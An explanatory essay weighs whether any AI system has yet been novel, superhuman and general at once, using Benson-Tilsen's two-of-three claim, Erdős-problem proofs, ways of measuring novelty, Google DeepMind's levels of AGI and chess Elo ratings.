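# Has any AI system yet been novel, superhuman and general at once?

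## The claim that AI manages only two of the three

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems outperform people at a growing number of tasks, including chess and predicting protein structures. Researchers disagree about what these successes show. Some are narrow, as in chess, and others, such as a comic verse written in half a second, add nothing new and useful. A harder question is whether any AI system has yet been novel, superhuman and general at once. Such a system would have to produce something new and useful, do it better than people could, and draw on an understanding that carries over from one field to another.

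In 2025 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who used to work on AI safety, answered that none had. His two-of-three claim is that current AI can have at most two of the three properties in any one performance. He made it in a comment of fewer than 200 words on LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of the argument about the risks of advanced AI. The comment is in a thread of his short posts titled *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood*, after the opening words of another post.

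Benson-Tilsen trained as a mathematician. According to a short biography, Foresight Institute's *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen*, he took his degree at the University of Chicago and in June 2017 joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how very capable AI might escape human control. He has since left. On Manifund, a site where donors fund charitable projects, he gives his present field as human intelligence enhancement and says he is trying to reduce the risk to human existence from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can work things out as broadly as humanity does. The claim therefore comes from someone who worries about the dangers of AI. In an earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he called the existence of today's language models (the programs behind chatbots) scary, though he guessed that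 AGI was probably decades away.

### What the three words ask for

Benson-Tilsen calls a system "interesting" if it "generates outputs that are novel and useful", "superhuman" if it outperforms humans, and "general" if its performance is "reflective of understanding that is genuinely applicable cross-domain". "Novel" is a clearer label than "interesting", which has many everyday senses, but the definition should still require usefulness, because a random string of a million digits is almost certainly new but not useful.

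He names no human baseline for "superhuman", and his examples suggest that he sets the bar rather low in places. For instance, a system seems to qualify if it produces sentences faster than any writer could, even if they are no better than a good writer's.

"General" is the most demanding of the three, because it concerns the ability behind a piece of work, and an observer sees only the work. With people, observers can usually infer the ability from the work. In the essay on AGI, Benson-Tilsen gives the example of someone who says the right things about category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. Listeners infer that the speaker has a feel for the objects under discussion, and so could recognise the same structure in a new setting, or add or remove a property and sense which facts still hold. Benson-Tilsen thinks this inference fails for language models. Developers optimise them for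 tasks that are short, easy to score and rich in examples, so a model can learn to produce the right sentences without having the feel. On his account, a model's concepts are fixed and partial. They combine in new ways within some range, but they do not grow or change to fit a new context as a person's do.

This view of language models is open to dispute, and he offers it in the essay as a sketch. It does explain why he does not call a program "general" even when it answers questions on every subject in the encyclopedia.

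### The examples

Benson-Tilsen's leading case is AlphaFold, a system from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. When DeepMind unveiled it in 2020, it did far better than any rival method on a set of benchmark proteins, the magazine Prospect reported. Benson-Tilsen grants that its outputs are novel and superhuman but denies that they are general. What AlphaFold has learned about proteins doesn't help it with history or algebra. He says the same of "other Alphas", by which he presumably means DeepMind's related systems, such as the Go-playing AlphaGo.

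Benson-Tilsen calls language models a mix. They can search through material faster than any person could, and he allows that search is "weakly novel in a sense", since it turns up things the searcher did not have. But he sees little general understanding in it. In a separate comment on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, he asks what the invention of search engines would look like to someone who did not know that people had written the text on the screen. Computers that could not write a poem yesterday would seem, after a few keystrokes, to produce work on the level of the American poet Billy Collins. Search engines did bring a real jump in capability, but in one specific kind of task.

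Benson-Tilsen rates other language model abilities differently, such as quickly writing a poem in which every word begins with "m", or answering stock analogy questions quickly and accurately. He counts these as superhuman. He also counts them as weakly general, presumably because the model must handle meaning, sound and grammar together, though he gives no reason. But the results aren't interesting, since nobody needed such a poem. He rates image generators as superhuman, slightly novel and not really general.

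His last example is the methods developers use to train AI systems, considered as learners themselves. A good training method is general, because developers can apply it to many datasets, and its output is novel, because it is a trained model. But as a general learner, he writes, the method is subhuman. Arbital's *Superintelligent* defines a subhuman performance as one worse than most humans would give.

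| Performance | Novel and useful | Superhuman | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold and similar systems | Yes | Yes | No |
| Language models: fast search | Weakly | Yes | Not very |
| Language models: constrained poems, stock analogies | No | Yes | Weakly |
| Image generators | A little | Yes | Not really |
| Training methods, regarded as learners | Yes | No | Yes |

The comment gives no reason for calling training methods subhuman, but Benson-Tilsen's remarks on the Alignment Forum suggest one, which is that they need far more examples than a person does. He wrote there that he would be very surprised if a system soon matched modern models on language tasks after training on a thousandth of the human data. He argues that if a method learns this inefficiently, its successes are weak evidence that it contains whatever allows people both to learn from few examples and to come up with new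 ideas. This concerns him more than the expense. A critic can reply that an inefficient method may still acquire these abilities, and that the amount of data it needed would then not matter. Benson-Tilsen partly concedes this. He expects brute force to accomplish a good deal, and says that his argument would look silly if models were seen to produce plenty of genuinely new and useful insights.

The examples also support a narrower claim than the one he states. Performance is superhuman in four of the five rows. The only row that is firmly both novel and general is the one for training methods, where "performance" means making a model and human engineers do much of the work. The table lists no output of a trained model that is both novel and general, even below the level of a human expert. If the table is representative, the main difficulty in 2025 was combining novelty with generality, and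 superhuman performance was comparatively easy to achieve.

### One performance or one system

"At once" can be read strictly or loosely. On the strict, same-performance reading, a single piece of work, such as a proof, a predicted structure or a move in a game, must have all three properties. On the loose, same-system reading, it is enough for one system to show each property somewhere, even in three unrelated pieces of work.

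The loose reading is too easy to satisfy. Suppose a company sells a product named Castle, which contains a chess engine and an ordinary chatbot. The engine beats every grandmaster and has found a new opening move that professionals now copy. The chatbot talks passably about tax law, cookery and Latin grammar, and suppose it has some real understanding of them. A few lines of code send chess positions to the engine and everything else to the chatbot. On this reading, Castle has been novel, superhuman and general, even though it does nothing the two programs couldn't already do separately. The chatbot's answers are still no better than an expert's, and the engine doesn't use any of the chatbot's knowledge to choose its moves.

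Requiring a single trained network with no internal switch would tighten the loose reading. This would exclude Castle but not similar systems, because one network can learn both chess and Latin without either skill helping the other.

Benson-Tilsen's wording favours the strict reading. He says that AI can pick two of the three "for its performances", and he rates language models task by task, giving search and poetry different marks even though the same model may do both. But a single proof cannot show breadth the way it can show correctness. To judge whether general understanding lies behind it, one has to look at what it contains (whether it joins ideas from distant fields, for example) and at what else the same system can do. Facts about the whole system therefore still matter on the strict reading, but only as evidence about the one piece of work.

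### Kinds of AI system

The claim therefore depends largely on what kind of system did the work. Developers train a specialised system for a single kind of task, as DeepMind trained AlphaFold to predict protein structures. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, that learns from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. It writes by repeatedly making a prediction and adding it to the text so far.

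A general-purpose model is a language model that developers train for many kinds of task and that nobody built for the one at hand. Official definitions are similar. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, apply the term "general-purpose AI" to models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes systems that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks and excludes narrow ones such as self-driving cars. Both definitions concern range of use and do not require understanding, so Benson-Tilsen could agree that every chatbot is a general-purpose model without conceding that anything it does is general in his sense.

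A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, often at great length, before it answers. This uses more computing power for every question. Bengio and colleagues report that the extra steps have brought particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

Developers often improve such models by training with verifiable rewards. The model attempts many problems, a program checks each answer, and the training adjusts the network so that whatever led to correct answers becomes more likely. This works for mathematics and code, where a checker is easy to come by, but much less well for a eulogy or a foreign policy. Benson-Tilsen similarly complained that the AI of 2024 looked more impressive than it was because developers had trained it on short, clear, measurable tasks, which are also the easiest for people to check. A commenter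 in the same LessWrong thread, who used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 heavily at work, also found its intelligence very uneven and skewed towards verifiable fields. One user's impression is weak evidence, but it raises the question of whether skill that a model gains from checkable problems carries over to work that no program can mark.

Developers can also put a search program around a model. The program prompts the model for many variants of, say, a piece of code, runs and scores each one, and gives the best back to the model to vary again. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, works this way. If such a loop finds something new after a great many attempts, it is hard to tell how much is due to any understanding in the model and how much to the scoring and the number of attempts.

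In mathematics the checker is often Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions, with Lean versions, to ten problems whose main results had seen no progress for at least a decade (Willison, 2026). A Lean check can establish whether a proof is correct, but not whether anyone had the idea before or whether the theorem was worth proving.

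### A claim about the AI of 2025

Benson-Tilsen was writing about the "current AI" of 2025, and the evidence has since changed. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a geometry conjecture dating from 1946. The company emphasized that this was a general-purpose reasoning model that had not been trained specifically for mathematics, fitted with a program to search through proof strategies, or aimed at that problem. Quanta Magazine judged the proof to be the first historically significant one from an AI model.

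Nothing in Benson-Tilsen's list of examples looks much like this. A proof found in 2026 could show that the limit he described no longer holds, but only if the proof is novel, superhuman and general, which depends on how strictly each word is defined. Even then, it would not show that he misjudged the systems he was writing about.

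## How to tell whether an output is novel

Novelty is hard to check, though it looks the easiest of the three properties. Records of earlier proofs, molecules and chess moves are incomplete, and people disagree about how much of an old idea a new one may contain. AI adds another difficulty, because a system trained on much of the published literature may be repeating something its users have never seen.

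### New to the maker and new to history

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden calls an idea P-creative (for "psychological") if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who comes up with it. It is also H-creative (for "historical") if, so far as we know, nobody else has had it before. She imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Boden would call the girl creative even though Shakespeare used the image four centuries earlier, unless an adult had suggested parts of it to her. Benson-Tilsen's "novel and useful" is close to H-creativity but does not require surprise.

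In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, Benson-Tilsen calls psychologically novel ideas "originary", meaning that their holder worked them out and did not copy them. He argues that small children mostly learn what a chair is in this way, forming the concept largely by themselves and then attaching the word "chair" to it. He denies that language models and image generators learn like this, and he thinks anyone asking whether AGI is near should ask about this ability.

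The girl's simile is originary but not novel. If she had copied it from the play, it would be neither. Benson-Tilsen adds that a novel idea must be originary, which makes sense, because nobody can copy an idea that no one has had. But a novel output need not be originary. A program that plays random legal moves, without having any ideas, will soon reach a chess position that nobody has seen.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several of the hundreds of open problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. One of them, number 397, turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, so the result was not novel. It may still have been originary, if the model worked out the argument rather than reproducing it from its training text.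 The proof could look the same in both cases, and telling them apart would require control over the training text, such as a cut-off date.

### Combining, exploring and transforming

New ideas also differ in how they relate to old ones. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) distinguishes combination, exploration and transformation. Combination joins familiar ideas that people had not joined before, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploration produces something new, such as a sonnet, within an accepted style of thinking, which Boden calls a conceptual space. Transformation changes one of the rules that define the space, so that people can have ideas the old rules excluded. Boden's example is Friedrich von Kekulé's proposal that benzene is a ring, which broke the rule that all organic molecules are open strings of carbon atoms and made aromatic chemistry possible.

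Boden concedes that the line between exploration and transformation is not sharp. Any rule change, however trivial, allows something the old rules did not, so somebody has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental.

She also thought that combination would be the hardest of the three for a computer. A program can pair stored ideas endlessly, but few of the pairs are worth anything, and picking out the good ones takes general knowledge that no program had in 2009. Language models now have much of that knowledge, which may be why sceptics so often attribute the models' successes to combination.

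### Deductive and inductive closure

In his debate with Benson-Tilsen, Demski describes two upper limits on what a model trained on human text could achieve. The lower one, which he credits to a participant in an earlier discussion, is the deductive closure of human knowledge, meaning everything that follows from some combination of things people already know. A model that had memorised the literature and reasoned reliably could combine two facts to derive a third, combine that with a fourth, and so on. For example, one journal might report that a drug blocks a certain protein, and another that a certain rash never develops without that protein. The closure then includes the conclusion that the drug should prevent the rash, even if nobody has read both papers.

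The inductive closure is larger. It adds every pattern one could infer from the known data points, then everything that follows from those patterns, and then any further patterns in the results.

Demski's evidence that models can do some of this is a 2024 experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, known as "connect the dots". They further trained a language model on only the distances between an unnamed city and various known ones. Each distance is compatible with a whole circle of places, so no single distance identified the city. According to the summary that Demski quotes in a separate post, the model could then identify the city as Paris and use this to answer other questions, without worked examples in its prompt or written-out reasoning. In another version, a model trained only on individual coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations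 for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes the general finding that a model can learn a fact from pieces of data that are each insufficient to establish it, and can apply the fact to tasks unlike those it trained on.

Benson-Tilsen thinks the model already had the concept of Paris and merely attached it to a new label, which is "not the important part". Demski admits that the set-up is artificial, since people already knew the answers, but he takes it to show that models are slightly creative and expects this ability to grow. The experiment shows that training can give a model knowledge that is nowhere in its training text, but not that such knowledge can be new to the world. A result from 2024 is also weak evidence about the models of late 2026 either way.

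In mathematics, at least, the lower ceiling is less restrictive than it sounds. The deductive closure of the accepted axioms contains every theorem that follows from them, including theorems that would take a thousand years to find. A proof of a famous conjecture from those axioms would therefore be inside the closure, but it would still be considered new. Knowing how hard the proof was to reach is more useful than knowing that it was inside the closure.

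### Hint length

The mathematician Timothy Gowers suggests a way to measure a proof's novelty in his contribution to *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* by Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026). The hint length of a proof is the smallest number of bits (zeros and ones) that would give experts enough hints to reconstruct it. The idea came up in Gowers's research group, and he calls it "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it.

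A hint's length in bits can be measured with a hypothetical book that lists hints beside their binary codes and gives the shortest codes to the hints that are most often useful. "Look for a proof" might be 0 and "look for a counterexample" might be 1. Ideas already in the literature add little to the length, because an expert either knows them or needs only a generic hint to look them up.

An expert who lacks a hint of *k* bits can instead try all 2^*k* possible sequences. Gowers therefore proposes that the time needed to find a proof is something like 2^*k* + *t*, where *t* is the time needed to reconstruct the proof from the right hints.

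Suppose each sequence takes an hour to try and the reconstruction time *t* is 100 hours. If *k* = 10, there are 1,024 sequences and the total time is 1,124 hours, a little over half a working year of 2,000 hours. If *k* = 20, there are 1,048,576 sequences and the total is 1,048,676 hours, or about 524 working years. Raising *t* to 1,000 hours would increase the total by 80% when *k* = 10, but by less than 0.1% when *k* = 20.

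Speed helps less than one might expect. A machine that tried one sequence per second would get through all the 20-bit sequences in about twelve days, but would need roughly 35,000 years for all the 40-bit ones. Since 2^10 is about a thousand, a machine a thousand times faster can search sequences only about ten bits longer in the same time.

Gowers himself raises objections to the measure. Some hints are short but very surprising. If nearly all experts believe a conjecture, "look for a counterexample" still counts as only one bit in the book, yet it redirects all their work. One repair is to measure a hint by its improbability, so that a hint to which experts had given a 1 in 64 chance would count as six bits. Some proofs are also simple but take a long time to find, because they use ideas from a remote field or ideas that, in Gowers's phrase, have "no right to work".

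The formula also leaves out the time spent exploring the tree of possible hint sequences. Each hint opens up a choice of further hints, and a mathematician may spend months on a bad branch. The omission can also make a proof look harder than it is. If an expert can tell that the first ten bits are right before looking for the next ten, a 20-bit search takes about 2,048 tries instead of a million. Gowers thinks one can adjust the measure to account for this, but he does not give a finished version, and he acknowledges that his application of it to OpenAI's geometry proof is speculative.

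Hint length measures difficulty, so it cannot replace a search of the literature. A theorem may have a hint length of zero and still be new because nobody had looked for it. But hint length does distinguish such a theorem from a new result that experts had tried hard to find. It also needs a date, because a proof becomes easier to reconstruct as experts learn more.

### How false novelty arises

In October 2025, staff at OpenAI mistook the results of a literature search for discoveries. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists Erdős's problems as open or solved. At the end of that month, 685 of its 1,105 problems were marked open. Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, posted that the company's model GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others, as eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts. Kevin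 Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then made the stronger claim that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, Fortune). GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the solutions. "Open" on the website meant only that Bloom did not know of a paper that solved the problem. Demis Hassabis, head of the rival laboratory Google DeepMind, wrote, "This is embarrassing." Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had amplified it apologised.

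The following month, Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney gave a more careful account in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). They credit the model with finding published solutions to ten problems and published partial progress on ten more, and with correcting a misprint in another. The work was useful, as Bloom had said at the time, but it was search, which Benson-Tilsen had already classed as superhuman and only weakly novel.

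A model can also present an old argument as its own. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) calls this risk "subconscious plagiarism". The team ran Google's Gemini on 700 problems that Bloom's site marked as open, used the model to filter the answers, and had human experts judge what remained. This dealt with 13 problems, of which eight already had solutions in the literature and five seemed to have new ones. The team had originally counted six new solutions, but found within a week of posting the paper that one was a rediscovery. By November, Liu put the number at four. A Lean check would not have exposed the duplicates. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard.

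A register kept by volunteers gives some idea of how often earlier work turns up for AI results that seemed novel. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports its counts up to mid-2026. In 57 cases, AI had worked on an Erdős problem without significant human help and nobody had identified comparable earlier work. In another 24, someone identified such work afterwards. So about three in ten of the apparent novelties had turned out to be doubtful or worse, and earlier work may yet be found for some of the 57.

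Problem 728 is one of the better supported cases of novelty. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), a forum member known as KoishiChan looked for an earlier solution and found none. KoishiChan had often found earlier solutions to other problems that AI had supposedly solved. The paper acknowledges that an earlier solution may still exist, which would refute the claim to novelty, and no search can rule this out. A novel result can also be unimportant. Liu describes this problem as minor and says that known methods were enough to solve it.

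Even a search of everything published could not always show that an output is novel, because some ideas circulate before anyone publishes them. Liu reports that when OpenAI released its solutions to ten open problems in August 2026, researchers in the field raised the possibility that key ideas came from their own unpublished work.

### Checking novelty by machine

If models produce hundreds of theorems, specialists will not have time to check each one against the literature. *Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) describes an attempt to automate this check. Porto cites a warning from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set AI systems problems from their own unpublished research. In the second round, some systems solved a problem by adapting a published proof line by line, keeping even its notation, without citing it.

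Porto's program uses a language model to translate a mathematical paper's statements into Lean. It then runs Lean's automatic tactics, which are routines that complete simple proofs. If one succeeds within seconds, the program marks the statement as trivial. Otherwise it looks for the statement in Mathlib, the large library of mathematics that Lean's users maintain. If Mathlib has no match, the program searches two indexes of theorems in ordinary mathematical language, with about nine million and eight million entries, and a language model judges whether any candidate is equivalent.

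A further test is meant for theorems that Mathlib already contains, where only the proof could be new. It measures the distance between two proofs as the fraction of their combined lemmas and definitions that only one of them uses. Two proofs that the square root of 2 is irrational shared 5 out of 18, which gives a distance of 0.72. Porto counts anything above 0.5 as a different proof. Mathematicians would call Euclid's and Euler's proofs that there are infinitely many primes different, but they scored exactly 0.5 and so did not pass, because the Lean translations of both had been reduced to a call to the same Mathlib lemma. The test compares Lean code, which may not preserve the ideas in the original proofs.

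A theorem's absence from Mathlib doesn't show that it is new, although some earlier work used this simpler test. Porto explains that the test would count as new the many published theorems that nobody has put into Lean, as well as trivial statements that nobody thought worth storing. For example, Porto's test set includes the statement that the sum of four even numbers is even, which a standard tactic proves immediately.

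In a harder test, Porto collected papers that their authors had withdrawn after learning that the results were already known, so the program should have recognised them as duplicates. Porto studied five closely and obtained faithful Lean statements for four, but the program flagged none of those four. The original results were too old for the indexes. One was a theorem that Hardy and Littlewood proved around 1928. Porto then searched by name for the twelve earlier works identified in the withdrawal notices, and neither index contained any of them.

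Four papers are too few to give an error rate, and the program is one person's unfinished work. The search for the twelve works is more informative, because no method of comparison can find a theorem that is missing from the index. The translations can also be wrong. In one, the model defined a property of numbers as simply "true", and Lean accepted the file. For now, a language model that searches the literature, as GPT-5 did in 2025, seems better at finding old results than a formal library, though it is also limited to what someone has put online. Outside mathematics there is often no exact statement to look up, and researchers have instead asked scientists to rate how new an idea seems.

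Porto's program also judges every statement separately. It would therefore miss a paper whose only novelty was to combine known results.

### Whether recombination counts

Some people would say that such a paper contains nothing new. *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (June 2025), a commentary from the research organisation RAND, observes that it isn't very hard to get a correct new result by linking several well-known facts in a simple chain. A more convincing sign of understanding would be a new concept that people can grasp once they hear it explained and can then build on. The commentary's examples include natural selection and Kekulé's ring, and it reports nothing comparable from a language model. It predates the proofs of 2026, but those proofs answer its objection only if they contain such concepts.

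Benson-Tilsen gives a reason to expect models to fall short here. Mathematicians publish finished arguments and leave out nearly all the false starts and the small judgements that led them to drop one line of thought and pursue another. Their papers contain the results of discovery but very little of the process, so a model trained on them may learn to rearrange concepts without learning how people form them. Liu reports a popular version of this view, that AI can never leave the "convex hull" of its training data, meaning the region that can be reached by mixing existing data points.

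This argument is serious for training on text but weaker for training with verifiable rewards, where the model makes its own false starts. The geometric picture is also misleading for mathematics, because a long chain of deductions can end far from where it began, while an average of known points always lies between them.

The best counterargument is that people also work mostly by recombination and exploration, so if recombination does not count as novel, very little human research does. Boden points out that Shakespeare's imagery depends on combination, and that even Mozart, or Crick and Watson, spent most of their time exploring conceptual spaces and only rarely transformed one. A commenter on Demski's post describes mathematical insight as something like a search, in which a mathematician thinks of five half-baked generalisations, throws out four, and finds that the fifth doesn't work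 either but leads to an interesting trick.

Finding the right combination is also hard. A field with a million known results has about 500 billion pairs, which is far too many to try one by one by Gowers's formula. Singling out one pair with no other guidance takes about 39 bits. Someone who finds the useful pair contributes the knowledge that the two results belong together, which neither result contained. The simple chains described in the RAND commentary are easy because someone has already narrowed down the choice.

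Recombination should count as novel in the ordinary sense if the result is useful and nobody had it before. The sceptics ask for something rarer, which Boden would call transformation. This standard is reasonable for an AI system but harder to apply, because somebody has to decide whether a change of concept was fundamental. The answer may take a long time to become clear. Chemists, for example, spent many years exploring what Kekulé's ring had made possible.

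## How to tell whether a performance is superhuman

A translation program may be worse than every professional translator, better than nearly everyone else, and a thousand times faster than all of them. Whether it is superhuman depends on the comparison group and the measure. People who use the word often leave one or both unstated.

### Choosing the humans

The easiest baseline to beat is the average adult. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar baseline, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and *A Definition of AGI* uses a well-educated adult. These baselines suit abilities that nearly everyone has, such as remembering a conversation, but they are too low for specialised skills. For example, a program whose Hungarian matched that of a first-year student would outperform almost everyone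 in Brazil at the language.

The skilled professional is a stricter baseline, and the best individual is stricter still. But the best individual is hard to find outside fields that hold contests. If that individual is one person in a million, a random sample of a thousand people has about a 0.1% chance of including them. Burnell and colleagues therefore report the percentage of their sample that a system outperforms. They consider requiring a system to match the sample's top score, but note that the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate.

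The strictest baseline is the best human team, with its tools and plenty of time. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a version of it to define superintelligence, which must outperform large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. This is often the right comparison in science, because scientists work in groups and use instruments. It can also change whether a system counts as superhuman. AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure from its chemical sequence better than any scientist can, but a laboratory that has the protein and a few months can often measure the structure directly. The judges of the 2020 benchmark used such measurements as the correct answers. AlphaFold is far quicker and cheaper than that laboratory, but usually not more accurate.

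A fair comparison also depends on what help each side gets. Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to have the same instructions and external tools. Otherwise, a test of memory for historical events could compare a person's memory with a search engine.

### Google DeepMind's levels

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) of Google DeepMind arranged several of these baselines into a scale, the "Levels of AGI" framework. It rates how well a system performs separately from the range of tasks it covers. Above Level 1, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults.

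| Level | Threshold | Examples among narrow systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 |
| 4. Virtuoso (later Exceptional) | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
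| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish |

Morris and colleagues put AlphaFold at Level 5 because it outperforms the world's top scientists at its one task. They put the chatbots of 2023, including ChatGPT, at Level 1 of the separate column for general systems. Those chatbots reached Level 2 at a few tasks, such as writing short essays and simple code, but not at most tasks. The placements are approximate. Although Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, it is only at Level 4, presumably because winning one match does not show that a machine outperforms everybody.

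The framework has changed little since. A September 2025 revision renamed Level 4 but kept its threshold, and it left AlphaFold at Level 5. The 2026 proposal by Burnell and colleagues, who include Morris and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, departs further from the original because it compares systems with the broader sample instead of skilled adults. That makes sense for the faculties it is meant to test, such as attention and memory, but its percentiles do not correspond to the old levels. If one adult in 500 can do research mathematics, a system could reach the 99th percentile of the broader sample and still be worse than all of those mathematicians.

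### Choosing the dimension

A machine can outperform people in quality, speed, cost, volume or reliability, and it may do well on one of these and badly on another. In late 2024, OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.5% on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, on which paid online workers averaged roughly 64%. It attempted each puzzle 1,024 times, at a cost of thousands of dollars per puzzle, while a person would have charged about five dollars. By the standard of the average worker, o3 was superhuman in quality but far more expensive. Models have since become much better, but when a developer reports a score without the cost, readers still can't tell whether the model outperformed people on cost as well.

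Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring speed separately from ability. A system's speed depends partly on how well it chooses a line of reasoning, but also on its hardware and network connection. Speed still matters to users, since a program that fixes a bug in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours.

Reliability is easy to overlook because a demonstration shows one attempt. Burnell and colleagues warn that a system can give wildly different results when it repeats a task. If a job has ten steps that must all be right, a system that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the job only about 35% of the time.

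If a program can check the answers, a developer can make up for low reliability by generating many of them. A model that finds a correct proof in only 5% of its attempts has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one in a hundred attempts, and the proof checker Lean can identify it. This doesn't work for legal advice, because the bad answers would look much like the good ones. A system that is quite unreliable by human standards may therefore produce superhuman results in mathematics.

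### Games

Chess avoids most of these difficulties. Both players follow the same rules and a clock limits their time, the result is not in dispute, and they can play again as often as they like. Chess federations rate players with a system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. If player A has the rating R_A and player B has R_B, the expected score of A in one game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B - R_A)/400)).

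A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5, while a player rated 400 points below the opponent has an expected score of 1/11, or about 0.09. Players gain rating points when they score more than expected and lose them when they score less, so the ratings move towards values that fit the results.

In December 2026 the highest-rated human was still Magnus Carlsen, at 2804, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). That was Carlsen's lowest rating since November 2010, and Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura were only 12 points behind. The formula gives Carlsen an expected score of about 0.52 against either of them. For programs, the usual reference is CCRL (2026), a group of testers who have chess engines play one another. Its list of May 2026 for fast games, which draws on nearly two million games by 2,782 programs, puts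 Stockfish 17.1 first at 3792. That is 988 points above Carlsen, whose expected score against it would be

E = 1/(1 + 10^(988/400)) ≈ 1/(1 + 295) ≈ 0.0034.

If Carlsen never won, this would amount to one draw in about 148 games.

The calculation is approximate, because Elo ratings are only meaningful relative to other players in the same pool. The engines on these lists play other engines, while Carlsen plays people, at a slower pace. An engine's rating also varies from list to list. Banks, in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (18th July)*, gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 3827 for a variant of chess that shuffles some of the starting pieces, and advises readers to compare several lists. For another shuffled variant, CCRL rated the same engine 4103 in February. But the gap is so large that these problems don't change the conclusion. Even if 3792 were 400 points too high, Carlsen could expect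 only about three points from a hundred games.

Even in games, a single score can fail to show a weakness. Researchers have found odd strategies that beat very strong Go programs but would not fool a competent amateur.

Science has nothing like an Elo rating because scientists do not compete repeatedly at the same task. Once someone publishes the first solution to a problem, everyone else can look it up. Researchers also choose their own problems, work on them for anything from a day to a decade, and produce results that are hard to rank against each other. Competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad do give everyone the same problems and the same hours, but those problems have known solutions that a talented teenager can find in an afternoon, so they test something rather different from research.

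### Problems that people failed to solve

The usual substitute is to give the machine a problem that people have tried and failed to solve. If it succeeds, it has done something the best people had not managed even with no time limit. This can be strong evidence, depending on how hard people tried, how many other problems the machine attempted, and how much work it did.

Suppose a suitable specialist has a 2% chance of solving a problem of ordinary difficulty in any week of work. If specialists have spent three weeks on it in total, there is a 94% chance that it is still open, so the fact that it is open is almost no evidence that it is unusually hard. If they have spent 200 weeks, the chance is under 2%, which is reason to suspect that the problem is harder than assumed. A problem's age is a poor guide to how much work specialists have done on it, because a question can sit unread in an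 old paper for fifty years. The work also has to be done by people with the right knowledge. Five hundred specialists in one field may fail to solve a problem that needs a standard tool from another. A machine that solves it by knowing both fields has outperformed those specialists, but perhaps not a team of two with one specialist from each field.

Selective reporting is a more general problem. Suppose one laboratory tries its model on ten open problems and solves five, and a second tries a thousand and also solves five. Both can announce that their AI has solved five open problems. If human specialists would have solved thirty of the second laboratory's thousand after a week on each, its model is well below their standard, but the announcement wouldn't reveal this. The Google team that ran Gemini on 700 of Erdős's problems reported how many it had attempted, so its 13 successes are informative.

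In most sciences, selective reporting also produces false results. If researchers test twenty useless drugs and each has a 5% chance of seeming to work by luck, the chance that at least one will seem to work is 64%. In mathematics, selective reporting distorts the estimate of the machine's ability, but a correct proof remains correct however many failures go unreported.

A list of open problems contains only problems that people have failed to solve, so it is a biased sample for comparing a machine with people. Suppose people solve 900 of a thousand problems, a weaker machine would solve 500, and the problems people find hard are no harder than the others for the machine. The machine will then solve about 50 of the 100 problems that people leave open. People have scored zero on these by definition, so the machine looks superhuman. But people have solved about 450 of the 500 problems that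 the machine cannot solve. In reality, people and the machine probably find many of the same problems hard, which would make the effect smaller. Even so, success on open problems doesn't show that the machine is better at mathematics in general, only that it can do some things that people had not done.

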